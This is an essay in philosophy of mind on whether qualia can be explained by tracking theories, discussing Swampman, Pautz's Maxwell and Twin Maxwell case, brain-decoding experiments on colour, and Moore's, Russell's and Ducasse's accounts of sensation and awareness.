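Donald Davidson's Swampman is a problem for the evolutionary account. Lightning strikes a log in a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of a living person, say the woman's neighbour. Swampman walks into her kitchen, looks at the tomato, says how red it is and reaches for it. His brain is in the same state as the neighbour's would be.

Swampman has no parents or ancestors, so natural selection has not given any of his states a function. On the evolutionary account, then, his states do not represent anything. If qualia are represented qualities, he has no qualia, and there is nothing it is like for him to look at the tomato or burn his hand on the stove.

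Dretske accepted this conclusion, and a physicalist can do so without contradiction. Swampman's history is physically different from the neighbour's, so he is not the kind of zombie that would refute physicalism. The idea that function depends on history also has some plausibility. If lightning produced an object exactly like a speedometer, the object would not be for measuring speed, and it could not give a wrong reading.

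But although we readily believe that a thing's function depends on its origin, whether someone is in pain seems to depend on how he is now. The case also makes it hard to see what effect the woman's awareness of redness has. The tomato's redness can still help to explain why she reaches for it, because the light it reflects sets off the process in her brain. But the same light sets off the same process in Swampman, who reaches for the tomato without being aware of its redness. If the evolutionary account is right, this difference in awareness is a difference in evolutionary history, which seems to make no difference to how either of them moves.

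The causal account has no difficulty with Swampman. Once he is living among red things, they regularly cause a certain state in him, so that state represents red. Each version of tracking therefore handles the case that is a problem for the other, and Tye combined them in 2000. On his mixed theory, evolutionary function determines what the states of evolved creatures represent, and causal links determine this for creatures with no evolutionary history.

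According to the course notes *inverted earth* (2009), Block responded that Swampman could travel to Inverted Earth too. The mixed theory applies the causal account to him, so his state would eventually come to represent green. Yet there seems no more reason to think that his experience would change than that the woman's would. Tye could accept the change for Swampman alone, but then moving to Inverted Earth would alter his qualia and not hers, even if their brains were exactly alike.

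Lalor (1998) argues in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that Swampman's states would come to represent things, but only because the structures involved persist for a causal reason that gives them a function. That function would come from recent history instead of evolution. This shortens the time for which Swampman represents nothing, but if he sees the tomato before his states have acquired any function, he still has no experience of red.

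Representationalists can avoid both thought experiments by denying, as Chalmers does, that what an experience represents depends on anything outside the head. Swampman then sees red from the start, and the woman still sees it on Inverted Earth. But their relation to red cannot then consist in tracking, since tracking links a brain to its surroundings. Pautz agrees that experience represents colours but denies that tracking explains how, arguing in part from differences between people's brains. Chalmers thinks that experiences represent in a special way that we cannot explain in functional terms.

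## An irreducible relation to qualities: Pautz's argument from the brain

Pautz agrees with representationalists that what the woman's experience is like depends on the qualities she is aware of, such as the red and the roundness that seem to be on the table. But he thinks the qualities she is aware of depend partly on what her brain does with the signals from her eyes, not only on what caused those signals. He argues that no tracking theory can allow for this, and that awareness is therefore a relation we cannot define in physical terms.

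### Maxwell and Twin Maxwell

Pautz's main example uses a standard theory of colour vision. Cells behind the cones add and subtract the cones' signals, forming two channels. Each channel has a resting firing rate, which light can raise or lower. People have reddish experiences when the red–green channel is above its resting rate and greenish ones when it is below. The yellow–blue channel works the same way, with yellowish experiences above the resting rate and bluish ones below.

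If light puts the red–green channel at +0.6 and the yellow–blue channel at −0.4, the theory predicts an experience that is 60 per cent reddish and 40 per cent bluish, a purple. Light of 500 nanometres lowers the red–green channel and leaves the yellow–blue channel at its resting rate, so it looks pure green. Nobody ordinarily sees a reddish green, because a channel cannot be above and below its resting rate at once.

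Pautz (2006) points out in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation* that natural selection did not settle every detail of this wiring. Our ancestors may have needed ripe fruit to stand out from leaves, but many slightly different ways of combining the signals would have served them equally well. He imagines a world in which chance mutations led to one of these other ways, so that people there have the same cones as we do but different connections behind them. Maxwell, in our world, and Twin Maxwell, in the other, look at squares that reflect light in exactly the same way.

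| | Maxwell | Twin Maxwell |
|---|---|---|
| Light reflected by the square | same | same |
| Response of the cones | same | same |
| Red–green channel | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Yellow–blue channel | +0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted experience | orange | pure red |

Both men's visual systems are working as they evolved to, in ordinary light, and surfaces like the square are the normal cause of each man's channel state. So the two states track the same property, just as a mercury thermometer and an electrical one can indicate the same temperature.

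The men's behaviour differs slightly. Suppose each sees a second square that reflects light a little differently from the first. Each square puts both of Maxwell's channels above their resting rates, so he readily groups the two together. Twin Maxwell's yellow–blue channel was at rest for the first square but is slightly active for the second, so he is less inclined to group them.

In outline, Pautz's argument is:

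1. What a colour experience is like depends wholly on which qualities the person is aware of, and these are not features of the brain.
2. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell could exist. They track the same property, but their brains process the signals differently.
3. They have different colour experiences.
4. So they are aware of different qualities.
5. If awareness were a tracking relation, they would be aware of the same quality.
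6. So awareness is not a tracking relation.

Representationalists accept step 1, so the argument is a problem for them in particular. An identity theorist such as Papineau rejects step 1 and can say that the men's experiences differ simply because their brain states do.

Pautz gives two arguments for step 3. The first is that if channel activity helps to determine what colours people experience, it should do so in Twin Maxwell's world too. This holds even for a dualist who thinks that only a law of nature links channel activity to colour experience, since the worlds differ only in a few details of evolution. Similarly, the law of gravity would have been the same if humans had evolved to be heavier. The second is that people with the same colour experiences should, other things being equal, be disposed to sort colours in the same way, and Maxwell and Twin Maxwell are not.

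Step 5 applies to the causal and evolutionary accounts of tracking, and to the theory that a state represents whatever must be present for actions based on it to succeed. On all these accounts, both men's states represent the same way of reflecting light.

Block's Inverted Earth case keeps the brain the same and changes the tracked colour, whereas Pautz keeps the tracked property the same and changes the brain. His argument is harder to resist because it doesn't require us to accept a change in experience that the person could never notice.

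Still, the difference between the men is subtle. Pautz, in *A Simple View of Consciousness*, adds cases where it is larger and evolution favours it:

- Yuck and Yum belong to different species and eat the same food. It poisons Yuck's species and nourishes Yum's. The same chemical in it acts on their taste systems, but it produces different patterns of nerve activity in each, and Yuck recoils while Yum wants more.
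- Mild and Severe come from separate communities and have the same kind of injury in the leg. Where Severe lives, bacteria are more plentiful and such injuries are more dangerous. Neurons in Severe's cortex respond to the injury by firing twice as fast as Mild's, and Severe attends to the leg more urgently.

A tracking theorist might say that Yuck's state represents the food as poisonous and Yum's represents it as nourishing. Pautz rules this out by supposing that the food is poisonous to Yuck and nourishing to Yum because of a second chemical, which affects neither of their taste systems. So neither state tracks whether the food is poisonous or nourishing. A tracking theorist then has to say that the food tastes the same to both, which is much harder to believe than that two men see the same shade of orange.

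### Experience, stimulus and brain

For several of the senses, Pautz asks whether experiences vary more closely with the stimulus or with the brain's response to it.

Pautz's clearest example is pain. Doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles the pain. So if John's pain is twice as intense as Jim's, the disturbance in John's body may be much less than twice as great. But the firing rates of neurons in many areas of the cortex rise in direct proportion to the pain, so John's neurons in those areas should fire about twice as fast as Jim's. Neuroscientists still disagree about which of these areas determine how intense a pain is.

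Taste is similar. The sweetness people report rises in proportion to the neural response, but not to the chemical property that causes it. Tastes that seem alike also go with similar patterns of activity across nerve fibres. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz reports the same for smell. Chemicals that smell alike often have little in common chemically, but the patterns they produce in the olfactory system resemble each other much as the smells do.

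For colour, Pautz cites Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who compared patterns of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex. Similar colours produced similar patterns, and the patterns formed a circle like the colour wheel when arranged by similarity. The V4 pattern for blue is closer to the one for purple than to the one for green. This matches how similar the colours look, but the similarities between their reflectances do not.

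A tracking theorist can reply that these comparisons depend on how we measure the stimulus. Pain may not rise in proportion to electric current, but it will rise in proportion to some more complicated function of the current, and perhaps pain represents that quantity. Byrne and Hilbert's four colour quantities are a proposal of this kind. But we would have no reason to choose such a function over any other, except that it matches how the nervous system responds. This supports Pautz's view that the brain's response better explains why experiences resemble each other as they do.

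The evidence is less clear on the difference between pure and mixed colours, which Maxwell and Twin Maxwell illustrate. Pautz says that cells in the LGN, a relay station between the eyes and the cortex, only roughly match the two channels, and he regards the two-channel model as a simplification. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* describes a different arrangement in the cortex, where cells seem to be tuned to many different hues, just as the cells that respond to tilted lines are tuned to many different angles. The brain may represent a hue by which of these cells respond most. In such a system, the difference between pure red and orange need not be a difference between one active channel and two. So neuroscientists have yet to find the neural difference that Pautz expects between pure and mixed colours. His cases about pain and taste do not depend on it.

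#### Reading colours from other people's brains

Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, tested whether the same colour produces similar brain activity in different people. As Dolan (2025) explains in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, they scanned 15 adults in two stages. In one, the volunteers watched a black-and-white chequerboard pattern move across the screen, which showed which parts of each person's visual cortex responded to which parts of the scene. The researchers matched the brains to one another using only these scans. In the other stage, the volunteers looked at expanding red, green or yellow rings, with each colour shown at two levels of brightness.

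The researchers then trained a computer program on some volunteers' responses to the coloured rings and tested it on a volunteer whose colour scans had not been used in training. It identified the colour the person was seeing significantly more often than chance. This worked partly because the brain's responses to colour vary across the visual field in a similar way in different people. In some brain areas, for example, the parts that process the centre of gaze responded more to yellow, and the parts that process the edges of the visual field responded more to red or green.

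The experiment has limits. According to Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way?*, all the volunteers had normal colour vision, and the scanner measures activity over millimetres of tissue, so it may miss fine detail in how neurons respond to colour. The researchers did not test blue. Bannert told Dolan that people's colour experiences could still differ drastically and that he and Bartels were "not trying to solve the problem of color qualia".

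The experiment also cannot help decide between Pautz and the tracking theorists. The volunteers had similar eyes and brains and saw the same rings, so on either view they should have had similar experiences. To test step 3 of Pautz's argument, researchers would need people who track the same property but process it differently, and Pautz says there are no obvious actual cases. When two people with normal sight see slightly different shades in the same paint chip, a tracking theorist can say that their visual systems respond to slightly different ranges of reflectance. On this account, both ranges are real colours and the chip has both. Pautz therefore relies on imaginary perceivers, and uses laboratory evidence to judge what their experiences would be like.

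#### What the evidence can settle

Suppose scientists could list the exact brain pattern that goes with every colour experience. Identity theorists, functionalists and dualists could all accept the list, and Pautz says the colour evidence fits all three views. Tracking theorists could accept the list too, because people in different brain states are usually tracking different things. They face a difficulty only because experiences seem to resemble each other in ways that the tracked properties do not.

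*In Defense of the Armchair* makes a general point about arguments of this sort by discussing naive realism, the view that the objects we see are themselves part of what our experiences are like. To argue from brain science that this view is false, critics need philosophical premises that naive realists reject.

Pautz's argument also has a philosophical premise, step 1, which is not based on laboratory results. His best argument for it is that just having an experience puts someone in a position to form beliefs about certain qualities. Even if the woman had only ever hallucinated, her feverish experience of a tomato would enable her to think about roundness, which is not a feature of her brain state. It is hard to see how the experience could do this if it were only a brain state with no link to roundness. An identity theorist could reply that she acquires the idea of roundness by learning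 what normally causes such experiences, but this would not explain how someone who has only ever hallucinated acquires it. Pautz's argument is therefore strong for shape, but it is less clear that redness is not a feature of the brain, since identity theorists believe that it is.

### How tracking theorists can reply

The simplest reply is to deny step 3 and say that Maxwell and Twin Maxwell have the same experience, however different their brains are. This is consistent, but for Mild and Severe it means that someone's nervous system can respond twice as strongly to an injury, and make them far more concerned about it, without the injury hurting more.

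In *No problem*, Hilbert and Klein defend the tracking theory against Pautz, though they say they do not believe it. In his reply, *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, Pautz (2014) agrees that intuitions about inverted colours or brains in vats do not easily refute the theory. He thinks the real problem is that it conflicts with decades of research on perception and the brain.

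Another reply is that the two men track different properties. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)*, Eric Thomson suggests Dretske could say that different wiring extracts different information from the same cones, much as readers can take different information from a photograph of a newspaper. This would answer Pautz if Twin Maxwell's wiring discarded something that Maxwell's kept. But Pautz can suppose that the wiring only recodes the signals, so that every pattern of cone activity still has its own channel state. Then no information is lost, and the two men's states indicate the same things.

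Tracking theorists could also say that Twin Maxwell's visual system is not working properly, so what normally causes his state does not determine what it represents. Pautz answers that both men's visual systems evolved naturally and serve them equally well. If only Maxwell's wiring were correct, we would have been remarkably lucky to evolve it rather than one of the many alternatives.

A more detailed version of the theory treats the channels separately. Perhaps Maxwell's red–green channel at +0.5 represents the square as half red, and his yellow–blue channel at +0.5 represents it as half yellow. Twin Maxwell's channels are at +1.0 and 0. In his world, half-red surfaces normally cause +1.0 in the red–green channel, and half-yellow surfaces normally cause 0 in the yellow–blue channel, so his channels represent the same two quantities on different scales.

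The most promising reply is that awareness depends on two factors, what normally causes a state and what the state does inside the person. Maxwell and his twin share one factor but not the other, so they can be aware of different colours. The Brains Blog argues that Pautz's case refutes only theories that appeal to causes alone. Pautz objects that a two-factor theorist must provide a general rule for deriving a quality from a brain state's causes and internal role, like the rule physicists use to combine two forces into one. Nobody has such a rule. The Brains Blog replies that this is a well-known difficulty for theories of representation in general and has nothing to do with the case of Maxwell and his twin.

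Pautz has no rule either, since he cannot say why one channel state makes Maxwell aware of orange and another makes Twin Maxwell aware of pure red. The lack of a rule is a problem for both sides, but a worse one for the two-factor theorist. She claims that awareness is nothing more than a certain physical relation, so she has to be able to say, at least in outline, which relation it is. Pautz says the relation is not physical, so he needs a rule only to say when people stand in it.

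She could still say that awareness is some physical relation that nobody has thought of yet. Byrne and Tye have defended a reply like this, citing the complexity of the senses and how little we know about them. Pautz answers that more facts about the brain will not help, just as nobody could find out what gives Chinese characters their meanings by studying their shapes. He is right about the shapes, but someone who studied how people use the characters could find out, and Pautz cannot be certain that we won't make a similar discovery about perception.

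### From "not tracking" to "irreducible"

Even if awareness is not tracking, it could be another physical relation that depends only on what goes on inside a person. But it is hard to say what this relation would be, since nothing inside the woman's head is round or, on Pautz's view, red. It also could not involve causes in her surroundings if, as Pautz holds, a brain just like hers, alone in empty space, could have the same experience.

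One option is to define awareness by a list. A person is aware of a quality if she is in brain state A and the quality is red, or she is in brain state B and the quality is green, and so on. Pautz raises two problems. First, a list of actual creatures' brain states leaves out possible creatures with different brains, who are perhaps aware of different qualities. Second, countless lists give the same results for every human being but different results for some alien species. One might pair an alien's brain state with a colour, and another might pair it with a quality unlike anything we have experienced. Our use of the word "aware" doesn't determine which of these lists defines it. So if awareness were such a relation, there would often be no fact about what the alien was aware of, or what its experience was like. The identity theorist's many candidates for redness are less of a problem, because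 they all occur together, whereas these lists give different results for whole ranges of experience.

Another option is to define awareness by behaviour, so that a person is aware of whatever qualities would make best sense of what she does. Pautz objects that many different assignments of qualities would make equally good sense of the same behaviour. He concludes that awareness is a single, irreducible relation between people and qualities, and that we can refer to it without a list because it is simple. He argues by ruling out alternatives, so his argument is only as strong as his survey of them.

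### Qualities that nothing has

In 2006 Pautz also argued against the view that awareness is irreducible but the colours we are aware of are ways of reflecting light. The two squares reflect light in the same way, but Maxwell is aware of orange and Twin Maxwell of pure red. If each colour is a way of reflecting light, at least one man is wrong about his square. If Maxwell is right, it would be a fluke that we see the true colours of things, because we could easily have had Twin Maxwell's wiring. Pautz adds that a belief that is true by accident does not seem to be knowledge.

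One way to avoid the fluke is to say that colours are irreducible qualities, and that a surface has whichever one it normally makes its perceivers aware of. Both men are then right about their squares. But suppose two species like them ate the same fruit. The fruit would be both pure red and reddish yellow all over, and these colours seem incompatible.

Pautz therefore prefers a third view, on which colours exist but nothing has them. Neither the tomato, the woman's brain nor her experience is red in the sense that matters here. The tomato only appears to be red in this sense, and the same goes for tastes and for the hurtfulness that seems to be in an injured leg. Critics object that this makes perception a permanent illusion, and Pautz replies that he does not see what is wrong with that.

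This view handles the fever case well. The woman is aware of the same red in the kitchen and in bed, and nothing has that red in either place, so it does not matter that only the kitchen contains a tomato. The view also explains why the red seems to be on the tomato, since her experience presents it as being there.

It is harder to say what these qualities are. Pautz compares awareness of them to a false belief. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a round thing in the next room still has a belief about roundness. But other things are round, whereas on Pautz's view nothing is red. Some philosophers, such as Angela Mendelovici and Uriah Kriegel, deny that a property can exist if nothing has it. Pautz argues that these qualities must exist because we can say true things about them, for example that red is more like orange than like green. This is weak evidence, since it also seems true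 that Sherlock Holmes is more like Hercule Poirot than like Macbeth, and that doesn't show that Holmes exists.

Shape raises another difficulty. If the brain alone determines which shapes a person is aware of, it seems to be luck that tomatoes really have the round shape we experience. Pautz used the same reasoning to argue that tomatoes are not red. Chalmers accepts that nothing has the perfect roundness we experience, and says that tomatoes only have some less familiar physical property that we call "round". Philosophers who think tomatoes really are round need to explain why our experience matches their shape. Pautz has suggested an explanation but thinks it faces problems. So anyone who finds it incredible that tomatoes are not round has a reason to distrust Pautz's argument about colour.

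### Irreducible, but perhaps fixed by the brain

Even if Pautz is right that awareness is irreducible, it may still depend wholly on the physical world. G. E. Moore thought that goodness was a simple property, indefinable in natural terms, but that two actions alike in every natural respect could not differ in goodness. Awareness could likewise be something over and above the workings of the woman's brain, even though any being with her physical nature and surroundings would have to be aware of the same red. Zombies would then be impossible, and physicalism would be true in the loose sense that the physical facts fix all the others. If instead only a law of nature connects her brain with her awareness, zombies are possible and property dualism is true.

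In *A Simple View of Consciousness*, Pautz sees little difference between these positions. Both add the same relation to the world, and both need basic principles to connect it with brain states. They differ only about whether those principles could have been false. He leans towards dualism for two reasons. First, zombies seem possible, and the usual reasons for denying this, such as simplicity and the need for experience to affect behaviour, support only theories that reduce awareness to something physical. Second, he doubts that completely distinct things can be necessarily connected when we have no special reason to think so.

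Pautz's later work on brains in vats is more favourable to physicalism. He suggests that physicalists who believe experience depends only on the brain should adopt what he calls the internal grounding view. One fact grounds another if the second holds because of the first, as an apple is coloured because it is red. On the internal grounding view, the woman's reddish experience can be identical with a brain state, as identity theorists believe, and that brain state grounds the further fact that she stands in an irreducible relation to red and to roundness. So an identity theorist can accept that the experience is necessarily an experience as of something round, which Papineau denies.

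The view lets physicalists accept Pautz's argument, but, as he acknowledges, it seems to make each link between a brain state and a quality a basic fact with no explanation. It is also odd that only some physical states have such links. The woman's early visual system and a car engine are both full of complex activity that does not amount to awareness of anything.

It is unclear why one pattern of firing should make the woman aware of red and not of green or the taste of liquorice. The pattern contains nothing red, and under other circumstances anything might have caused it. Pautz compares awareness with the relation between an object and the number that gives its mass in grams. A stone is linked to the number 5 because of what the stone is like in itself, although the number is not in the stone. But we understand that link, because someone chose the gram as a unit and a stone with twice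 the mass has twice the number. Nobody chose the link between a brain state and red, and we do not know of any rule that it follows.

Pautz hopes that neuroscientists will find a general rule for working out, from a brain alone, what shapes and colours a person is aware of. Such a rule would make the links between brain and quality look less arbitrary. Present methods do not provide one. Bannert and Bartels's program could match a pattern of activity with red because the researchers had labelled the scans they recorded while people looked at red rings. It relied on the known connection between pattern and colour, so it could not explain that connection. A general rule would be an advance, since it might predict the colours that a creature with an unfamiliar brain would see. But a dualist could treat the same rule as one of Chalmers's psychophysical laws, so finding it would not show whether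 the link between brain and quality is necessary or could have been different.

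## Moore and Russell: a sensation as a quality plus an awareness of it

When Pautz separates the red from the woman's awareness of it, he is using a distinction that Moore (1903) drew for a different purpose. Many British philosophers at the time were idealists, who held that reality is mental or spiritual. In *The Refutation of Idealism*, Moore attacked the claim that to exist is to be experienced, which he thought all their arguments needed. He suspected that people believed it only because they confused colours with experiences of colours, and he spent the second half of the paper distinguishing the two.

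### Blue and the sensation of blue

Moore starts with two sensations, one of blue and one of green. They are alike, since both are sensations, and they also differ. He calls what they share "consciousness" and what distinguishes them the "object" of each sensation. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A sensation of blue contains consciousness, which all sensations share, and blue, which a sensation of green lacks.
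2. To say that a sensation of blue exists is to say, at least, that consciousness exists.
3. To say that blue exists is not to say that consciousness exists.
4. So blue is not the sensation of blue.

Moore says that anyone who equates blue with the sensation of blue is equating a part of the sensation with the whole, or with its other part, the awareness. An idealist makes this mistake by saying that blue could not exist unsensed because blue is the sensation of blue.

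Step 1 is weaker than it looks, because things can be alike in one way and different in another without having two ingredients. Squares and triangles are both shapes, but a square is not made of shape plus an element that triangles lack. Sensing blue and sensing green may likewise be two kinds of sensing. Moore needs another reason to think that blue is something separate from the awareness of it.

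### The blue bead

Some idealists agreed that blue and the sensation of blue are distinct, but said that blue is the "content" of the sensation. Moore asks what "content" could mean here. We can say that blue is part of the content of a blue bead, along with the glass. If blue is the content of a sensation in the same sense, then the sensation consists of consciousness and blue, as the bead consists of glass and blue, and blue is a quality of the consciousness.

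Moore thinks that this leaves out the most important thing. The bead is blue, but it is not aware of blue. If someone's consciousness were blue in the way the bead is, it would be a blue awareness, but that would not make it an awareness *of* blue. Moore admits that he cannot tell for certain by introspection whether his awareness is blue, and he sees no reason to think it is, but he is sure that it is an awareness of blue. He calls the relation between the awareness and blue unique, because it is neither the relation of a quality to the thing that has it nor that of one part of a thing to another. He thinks every case of knowing something involves this same relation.

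The bead is a good test for theories of qualia. If a property dualist says only that the woman's brain has a non-physical redness, he is attributing to it something like the bead's colour, and he still has to explain why she is aware of it. He can answer, as Robinson does, that this redness is itself a kind of consciousness, but then he has rejected Moore's distinction between a quality and the awareness of it.

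Moore concludes from his analysis that if having a sensation is already being aware of something distinct from it, nobody has to work out how to get outside the circle of their own ideas to the world. "Merely to have a sensation is already to be outside that circle," he writes.

### Looking for the awareness

According to Moore, so many philosophers missed the awareness in a sensation because, when we try to introspect the sensation of blue, we see only the blue, and the awareness seems "diaphanous". Unlike Tye, Moore thought that we can pick out the awareness if we look carefully enough and know that there is something to look for.

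*Moore on awareness, transparency, and Erlebnis* (Martinis, 2025) traces Moore's attempts to say how. In a 1910 paper, Moore suggested comparing sensations over time. When the woman looks at the tomato and then at a lime, the colour changes, but she is conscious of both colours in exactly the same sense, so her consciousness must be distinct from both. This makes the awareness easier to think about, but it repeats the 1903 argument, and the comparison with shapes applies to it too.

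At that time Moore believed that people could observe their own awareness as directly as they observe a colour. His contemporaries G. F. Stout and George Dawes Hicks objected that awareness is a way of knowing objects, not another object to be known. Stout compared being aware of a colour with jumping a ditch, and being aware of one's own sensation with jumping a jump. The ditch exists whether or not anyone jumps it, but the jump is just the act of jumping.

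Later in 1910 Moore changed his mind. He now held that we are aware of colours as objects but "live through" our own acts of seeing and judging, an idea he found in a German book influenced by Edmund Husserl. Martinis thinks Stout and Hicks probably prompted the change, and that it helped Moore with his old difficulty. If awareness is never an object, that would explain why people who look for it find only the blue.

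Moore still wanted an observable difference between the awareness and its object, and in 1916 he offered one. Someone watching fireworks who sees a spark fade observes that it has ceased to exist. If she turns her head away instead, she stops seeing the spark but does not observe that it has ceased to exist. Her seeing, however, ceases to exist once she stops living through it. Moore concluded that mental acts depend on the person who has them in a way that the things she sees do not.

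Martinis doubts that we can observe this about mental acts in general. A writer may give up on a difficult passage and later find that the right words come to her unprompted, so perhaps she kept thinking about it unconsciously. A person's desire to adopt a cat seems to persist while they are not thinking about cats. Martinis concludes that introspection alone cannot show that awareness and its objects are fundamentally different kinds of thing. Anyone who holds that one is physical and the other is not therefore needs further arguments.

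### What Moore leaves open

Even if Moore is right that the sensation of blue contains blue and an awareness of it, he has not shown that the blue is physical. He says reality may be spiritual for all he knows, and that he devoutly hopes it is. He also has not shown that blue ever exists unperceived. He believes it does, but admits he cannot refute someone who says that whatever exists is also experienced, because two distinct things might always occur together.

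Moore also has not shown that the awareness is non-physical. The needle of Tye's speedometer indicates a speed without moving at that speed, so a physical thing can be "of" something without having it as a quality. A tracking theorist can accept everything Moore says about the bead and add that awareness is a physical relation like the needle's to the speed.

Moore's argument does not show that there is any blue when someone has a sensation of it. He notes that the consciousness of blue might exist without the blue, and he rejects the usual reason for thinking otherwise. So Pautz, who thinks that nothing is red in the relevant sense, can accept Moore's analysis. Moore himself thought that awareness is a kind of knowing and that whatever we know is real. If he is right, the woman with a fever must be aware of some real red thing, although there is no tomato in her bedroom. Moore's paper does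 not discuss hallucination.

When Moore reprinted the paper in *Philosophical Studies* (1922), he wrote in the preface that it now seemed to him "very confused" and contained "a good many down-right mistakes". He included it because other philosophers kept referring to it.

By then he called the object of a sensation a "sense-datum". According to *Moore's Dilemma* (2014), he used the word for whatever is given as the object of sensory awareness, so his sense-data, unlike those of later theorists, are not non-physical by definition. He thought that philosophers should first identify these objects and then find out what they are. The essay points out that this assumes that every sensory experience has an object that really exists, and that all such objects share some interesting nature. The second assumption is no more obvious than the assumption that all the things a toddler has put in his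 mouth share a nature.

Snowdon (2007) argues in *G. E. Moore on Sense-data and Perception* that Moore spent his life on one question, whether sense-data are parts of the surfaces of the things we see. Suppose a plate beside the tomato looks oval from the woman's chair. If she is aware of something that really is oval, it is not the surface of the plate, because the plate is round. In 1918 Moore described an alternative, on which the thing she is aware of may be the surface and only seem oval. He thought nobody had the evidence to choose between these theories, and he still thought so in 1925. In 1953 he rejected the alternative and decided that sense-data could not be parts of surfaces.

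Scholars differ about what Moore believed in between. Martinis describes the sense-data of his 1913 paper as public and independent of the mind. According to *Moore's Dilemma*, he argues in the same paper that they are not identical with anything in our surroundings. Snowdon quotes him there as "extremely puzzled about the whole subject", which is probably the safest description of his view. Snowdon also observes that Moore said remarkably little about the awareness relation itself.

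### Russell's physical sense-data

Bertrand Russell was more decided than Moore. In *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics*, Russell (1914) holds that the patch of red the woman sees is physical and that her awareness of it is mental. He defines the physical as whatever physics deals with. He counts a thing as mental if it is aware of something, and a fact as mental if it contains such a thing. The red patch is not mental, because it is not aware of anything. The fact that the woman is aware of the patch is mental, because it contains her, and Russell calls this fact a "sensation". He thinks that people take colours to be mental because they confuse the sense-datum with the sensation.

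Russell uses the word "sensibilia" for things of the same kind as sense-data, whether or not anybody is aware of them. A sensibile becomes a sense-datum when someone becomes aware of it, just as a man becomes a husband by marrying. Russell says that if there could be a living human body with no mind, everything that would have been a sense-datum for its owner would still exist. In his words, "What the mind adds to sensibilia, in fact, is merely awareness." So if the woman had a mindless twin, the red patch would be there when the twin faced the tomato, and only the awareness would be missing. The twin would differ in this way from a zombie as Chalmers imagines it, which has no redness at all.

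Russell gives this argument that a red patch could exist without anyone to sense it:

1. One thing cannot exist without another, as a matter of logic, only if the other is part of it.
2. The person who senses the red patch is not part of the patch.
3. So the patch could, as far as logic goes, exist without her.

Step 1 is doubtful. A smile cannot exist without a face, yet the face does not seem to be part of the smile. If redness depends on the woman in the same way, Russell's argument fails. He claims only that he knows of no kind of logical dependence other than that of a whole on its parts.

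Russell accepts that redness depends on the eyes and brain, but he thinks it does so in the way that the look of a distant hill depends on fog, which does not make the look mental. He also thinks that sense-data probably never last unchanged once nobody is aware of them. This does not show that they are mental, since a flash of lightning is physical and does not last either.

An obvious objection is that a table looks brown to one person and shiny white to another, and it cannot be both colours in the same place. Russell answers that the two colours are in different places. Each observer's sense-data lie in a private space, and we construct the public space of physics by correlating these private spaces. On this view, the tomato is the class of all its appearances, including those it would present from places where nobody is standing. The red patch that the woman sees is one member of the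 class.

This theory can easily account for the fever. The red patch that the woman sees in bed is as real, and as physical, as the one she saw in the kitchen, because neither patch was a tomato. The two differ in how they are connected with other appearances. Unlike the patch in the kitchen, the one in the bedroom does not fit with what she can touch or what her neighbour sees. Russell adds that an unreal scene can still be an appearance of something. A banging door may cause a sleeper to dream of a naval battle, and the battle is how the door appears to someone in that state.

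It is less clear that Russell's red patches are physical in a sense that a physicalist today would accept. He says that molecules have no colour. He counts colours as part of physics because physicists can check their theories only against what they observe, and he hoped to define matter in terms of such observations. On the theory-based conception of the physical, the red patch would still be non-physical, because physical theories do not describe redness, and presumably the awareness would be non-physical too. Russell also says that the whole causal power of a thing lies in its matter, which he defines roughly as what its appearances approach as we get closer and closer. The red patch that the woman sees from her chair is an appearance from some distance away, so it is hard to see how it could help to move her hand.

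In *Letter to The Journal of Philosophy, July 8, 1915*, Russell (1915) replied to a journal that had quoted him as saying that sense-data are mental. He wrote that the sense-datum is "purely physical" and that only the fact of its being a datum is mental. He suggested finding out what is mental by asking what we would have to remove from the world to leave it without mind. He saw no reason to remove colours or noises, but thought we would have to remove perceiving, remembering and desiring. He thought that the facts we would remove must have something in common, but he did not know what it was.

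### Russell gives up the awareness

By 1919 Russell no longer believed that we can find the difference between the awareness and its object by observation. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) he went further and rejected his old argument for the difference, which he called "exceedingly simple". It held that the colour is physical and not mental, and the seeing is mental and not physical, so the seeing is not the colour. He still thought that the colour is physical, but he now allowed that it might be mental as well, in which case there is no reason to think that the colour and the seeing are two things.

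Russell also had a reason to think that the sensation and the patch of colour are one. If seeing a patch of red is being aware of it, there must be a subject that is aware, and Russell had come to regard this subject as a fiction. He thought we believe in it because the grammar of "I see red" requires it, not because we have ever observed it. Without a subject, he could see no way to distinguish the sensation from the patch. He concluded that the sensation "simply is that patch of colour", and is part of what physics is concerned with. William James had also held this view, now known as neutral monism, on which the same items belong to the mind when grouped in one way and to the physical world when grouped in another.

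If the sensation is only a patch of red, having it is not a way of knowing anything. Russell accepts this but says sensations lead to knowledge through their effects. The red patch is a sign of things that usually go with it, such as a certain feel and taste, and it leaves memories.

Russell's reason for dropping the subject is good as far as it goes, since a sentence's grammar does not guarantee that each word stands for something. But the distinction between felt and unfelt qualities does not depend on a subject in his sense. Russell believed that there are probably patches of the same general kind that nobody experiences, and he said that a patch becomes a sensation only through a certain sort of contact with a living body. He thus replaced awareness, the mental relation between a person and a colour in his 1914 account, with a bodily relation, so he still needs to explain why this sort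 of contact makes a colour felt.

### Sensing blue and dancing a waltz

Russell kept the patch of colour and dropped the awareness. C. J. Ducasse, an American philosopher, kept the awareness and dropped the patch in his essay for the 1942 volume *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore*. He thought sentences such as "I sense blue" had misled Moore because they look like "I jump the ditch". Some verbs take an object that is not a separate thing. When a couple dances a waltz, for example, the waltz is just a way of dancing. Ducasse proposed that blue is likewise a way of sensing, so that to sense blue is to sense "bluely". Philosophers call this the adverbial theory because it turns the word for the colour into an adverb.

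Ducasse's view is the strongest reply to Moore because it explains everything that Moore began with. Sensations of blue and of green are alike because both are sensing, and they differ because they are different ways of sensing, much as a waltz and a tango are different ways of dancing. We do not need a second item to account for the difference. Ducasse could also agree that blue is not the same as consciousness in general, since people can be conscious without sensing blue, just as they can dance without waltzing. It would also follow that this blue cannot exist unless someone senses it. Stout compared the colour to a ditch that someone jumps, but on Ducasse's view it is the jump itself.

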